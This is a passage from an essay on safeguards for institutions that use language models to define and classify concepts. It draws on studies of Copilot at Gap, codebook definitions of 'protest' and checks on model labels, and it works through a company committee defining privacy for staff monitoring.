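Employers could require a careful procedure for using AI, but the requirement can itself cause problems. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, who worked in pairs to write plans for using AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs could work however they liked. The other half had to meet by video, discuss the plan aloud and have Microsoft's Copilot draft it from the transcript. The pairs who had to follow this procedure produced fewer documents, and their documents were worse.

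The protocol was meant to improve collaboration, so the study offers no direct evidence about conceptual diversity. It does show that a required procedure can easily break down. Of the 165 participants under the protocol whom the researchers could classify, 77 never managed to meet their partner online, 51 met but did not use Copilot together, and only 37 did what the protocol asked. Everyone under the protocol also worked in the afternoon, while the comparison group worked in the morning, so the protocol may not be the only cause of the difference between the groups.

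In a separate task, the same employees received training that presented Copilot as a "thought partner" to question and correct. This group's best documents were better than the best from people given ordinary technical training. This comparison has the same morning and afternoon problem, and the language model that graded the documents was sensitive to their length. All five researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

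### Writing the definition before the model labels anything

For researchers who sort texts with a model, thinking first means writing the codebook themselves. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, argue that LLMs make this step tempting to skip. Human assistants would ask "Do labour strikes count?" or "How many people must be present?", and the researcher would have to decide. A model given only the word "protest" returns plausible labels even if the researcher hasn't decided.

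Halterman and Keith distinguish between giving a model the bare word, a dictionary entry, or a *stipulative definition*, which fixes what the word will cover in one study. Four established projects show how far stipulative definitions of "protest" can differ. ACE was a programme for extracting information from text, ACLED is a dataset on conflict and protest, CAMEO is a scheme for classifying political events, and the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC) records protests in the United States.

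| Does it count as a protest? | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person protesting alone | No, needs "a large number" | No, needs at least three | Implicitly yes | Yes |
| Violence by the protesters | Yes | No | Yes, as a "riot" | Yes |
| An online protest | Probably not | No | Not mentioned | Yes |
| A labour strike | Yes | No | Yes, as a subclass | Not recorded |

Each of these codebooks serves a different purpose, so none is the accurate one. A model given only the word has to settle all four rows itself, and the researcher may never learn how it did so.

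Statistical correction cannot repair the omission. In a common method, called prediction-powered inference, the model labels every text, people label a random sample, and the researcher subtracts the model's average error:

corrected share = model's share in all texts − (model's share in the sample − people's share in the sample)

Suppose a model finds protests in 30% of 10,000 news articles. In a sample of 1,000, it finds them in 31% and people find them in 25%. The corrected share is 30 − (31 − 25), or 24%. But suppose the researcher wanted to count only peaceful protests and never wrote that down, so the people counted riots too. If riots make up 6% of the articles, the right answer is 18%. The correction adjusts the model's estimate to match human labels that were wrong for the study, and a model that matched those labels perfectly would also report 24%.

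The error can even reverse a conclusion. If peaceful protests add one percentage point to the opposition's vote and violent ones take away five, a researcher who includes one violent protest for every four peaceful ones will find an average effect of −0.2 points. She might conclude that protests slightly hurt the opposition, although the peaceful protests she meant to study helped it.

Halterman and Keith showed this kind of bias in a simulation, which they ran 250 times for each setup. They gave peaceful protests a small positive effect and violent ones a strong negative effect, then generated 1,000 error-free human labels and 10,000 noisier model labels. With a complete codebook, a correction method recovered the true effect on average, and a more accurate model made the estimate more precise. When the codebook did not mention violence, the estimate was biased however accurate the model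 was.

The simulation used no real texts and no real LLM, and the researchers built the importance of violence into it. It shows that the bias can occur, but not how often it distorts published work. Halterman and Keith give real examples of researchers skipping the step, including an earlier study of their own on police inaction in India, which never defined what it meant for the police to "intervene".

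By one estimate, a careful researcher could spend two weeks on the definition, a day labelling a sample by hand and about $10 on the model. Doing everything by hand might take two years, including the time to win a grant. A longer codebook has another drawback, because models can struggle with long instructions.

The safeguard is weaker for contested concepts than for "protest". A codebook for "privacy" can show which account of the concept a team chose, but not whether the choice was good. Halterman and Keith assume that each text has a correct label once the codebook is complete, and they set aside tasks that are truly ambiguous. Their practical test of completeness is that two experts working independently from the codebook should agree almost perfectly. The experts must not see the model's labels first, because seeing the same suggestions can itself make them agree.

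Models can still help at this stage by finding awkward cases. Halterman and Keith say it is an open question whether such help makes researchers too confident that their codebook is complete. For *From Assistance to Autonomy* (2025), Kirsten, Borgert and colleagues interviewed 15 researchers who analyse qualitative data. The paper sets out options ranging from minimal to high AI involvement. In one option, a model suggests parts of a codebook and a researcher has to approve each part. The interviewees were open to help but wanted to stay in control. However, Choi's policy experts also had the final say over their topics and kept many of GPT-4's definitions, so approval is a weaker safeguard than writing the definition first.

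### Records, borderline cases and appeals

Institutions need safeguards for authority as well as accuracy. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an online content moderation system, which they credit to Dave Wilner, that uses a model's inconsistency as a warning. The model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the post to the people who write the policy, who may find that the policy's wording is unclear.

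This safeguard keeps people in charge of cases that are hard for the model, but it requires extra queries and staff time. It misses cases in which the model is confident and people disagree. If the model gave the control account under every paraphrase, the safeguard would never refer the keystroke log to a person, so the institution would also need to check a random sample of the cases in which all the verdicts matched.

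A more speculative proposal would replace abstract rules with precedents. The model would classify a new post by whether it is more like an example that moderators allowed or one that they banned, and generate an explanation. People could dispute the comparison. Whoever chooses the examples would have considerable influence over the concept.

To hold anyone responsible for a definition, people also need to know where it came from. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, proposes *hybrid authorship graphs*, which link people, models and texts. If a chatbot drafted a definition and a manager edited it, the graph would connect the text to both. If a developer later trained a model on that text, another link would record it. Srivastava measures doubt about who wrote a text by its *authorship entropy*:

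H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the probability that author *a* wrote it. If a reader is certain, H is 0. If a person and three models are equally likely, H is 2 bits.

To reduce this doubt, Srivastava suggests *proof of interaction*, a secure record that a person took a substantial part in writing the text. An editor might sign a passage after checking it, or the writing software might certify that someone had edited it. Srivastava acknowledges that the scheme would be tedious, could threaten privacy and might fail against people who fake their edits. Privacy is a concern because the simplest proof that an employee wrote a definition herself would be a log of her keystrokes. Srivastava points to cryptographic methods that could confirm the editing without revealing what she typed.

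Records like these would help researchers trace how AI-generated wording enters official documents. But they can't show where the ideas in a text came from, because a manager who restated a chatbot's account of privacy in her own words would be listed as the text's only author.

A right to contest addresses the result of using a machine-made definition rather than the definition's origin. The people affected would learn that a model had helped interpret a term, receive the reasons, and be able to appeal to someone with the power to change the result. Mason City's schools already had a committee for disputed books, but nobody sent it the 19 titles. The right therefore works better if a challenge suspends the decision until people have reviewed it. This causes delay, which may be hard to accept when, as in Iowa, officials fear breaking the law in the meantime.

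### Safeguards that conflict

An answer that gives several accounts of a term is often less useful than one that gives a single account. Someone who asks whether "boot" can mean part of a car wants a short answer, and a manager with a deadline may stop reading after the first of five accounts. Chatbots could give several accounts only for contested terms, but they would have to identify which terms are contested, and people can disagree about that.

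Variety between answers also conflicts with consistency. If employees asked a distributional model whether the keystroke log violates their privacy, some would get a yes and others a no, purely by chance. This might preserve a population's mixture of views, but it would be an unfair way to decide complaints. An institution needs varied accounts of a concept while it chooses a definition, and consistent decisions afterwards. Codebooks also reduce variety for the sake of consistency, by deliberately making a team's concepts more alike. The risk of lock-in then depends on whether the team can revise the codebook later.

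### The request about privacy, from start to finish

A member of a company committee deciding which forms of staff monitoring to allow could ask a chatbot "What does privacy mean?", be told that privacy is control over one's personal information, and paste that definition into the policy. Under that policy, any employee who had signed a consent form would have no grounds for complaint.

With safeguards, the three committee members start without the chatbot. Each writes down what privacy means and judges the same dozen cases. They then compare answers and note where they disagree. This takes perhaps an hour, and the experiment by Zhi and colleagues gives some reason to think it is worthwhile if the committee isn't in a hurry.

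Next, they ask two chatbots from different companies for the main rival accounts, the best objection to each, and a case where the accounts disagree. They check the replies against an encyclopedia of philosophy, in case both chatbots left out the same account. Then they apply the accounts to their own cases.

| Is this a loss of privacy? | Control over information | Contextual integrity | Freedom from surveillance |
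|---|---|---|---|
| A supervisor reads a keystroke log that staff agreed to | No | Depends on the norms of the workplace | Yes |
| The company secretly passes the log to a health insurer | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the logging onwards |
| A colleague repeats a medical secret told in confidence | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee can see from the table what it has to decide. The members think the colleague's gossip matters, so defining privacy as freedom from surveillance is too narrow for their purpose. They also doubt that staff who need their jobs can freely agree to a log, so a signature doesn't prove that the log respects privacy. They write a stipulative definition: "For this policy, monitoring invades privacy if it collects or passes on information in a way that staff could not reasonably expect, even if they have signed a consent form."

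The committee waits until this point to ask a chatbot to attack the draft, and does not ask it to choose the account. The reply shows that staff who have worked under constant surveillance for years will come to expect it, so the definition would permit whatever the company already does. The committee replaces "could not reasonably expect" with a list of permitted purposes and readers, and records its reasons.

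The company then wants a model to sort 2,000 past monitoring requests under the new definition. Two committee members independently label 100 of them without seeing the model's labels, and rewrite any clause that leads them to different answers. The model classifies every request under five paraphrases of the definition. Suppose its answers differ across the paraphrases for 160 requests. People decide those 160 and a random 100 of the other 1,840. If they overturn the model's answer on 10 of the 100, about 184 of the 1,840 consistent answers are probably wrong, and the committee should not rely on the model yet.

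The published policy lists the committee as its author, describes what the chatbots contributed and sets a date for review. An employee can challenge the definition and how it was applied to her log, and monitoring stops until the committee has heard her.

Some of the steps have stronger evidence than others. Zhi and colleagues tested starting alone, but on essays. Schaeffer and colleagues, among others, tested prompts that ask for variety, but mostly on wording and ideas. The need for a written definition follows from Halterman and Keith's statistical argument. The paraphrase check, the record of authorship and the right to challenge are proposals. The full procedure would take the committee several days. An employee who only wants to understand the word could spend perhaps a quarter of an hour writing down her own view, asking for the rival accounts and trying them on one case that bothers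 her.
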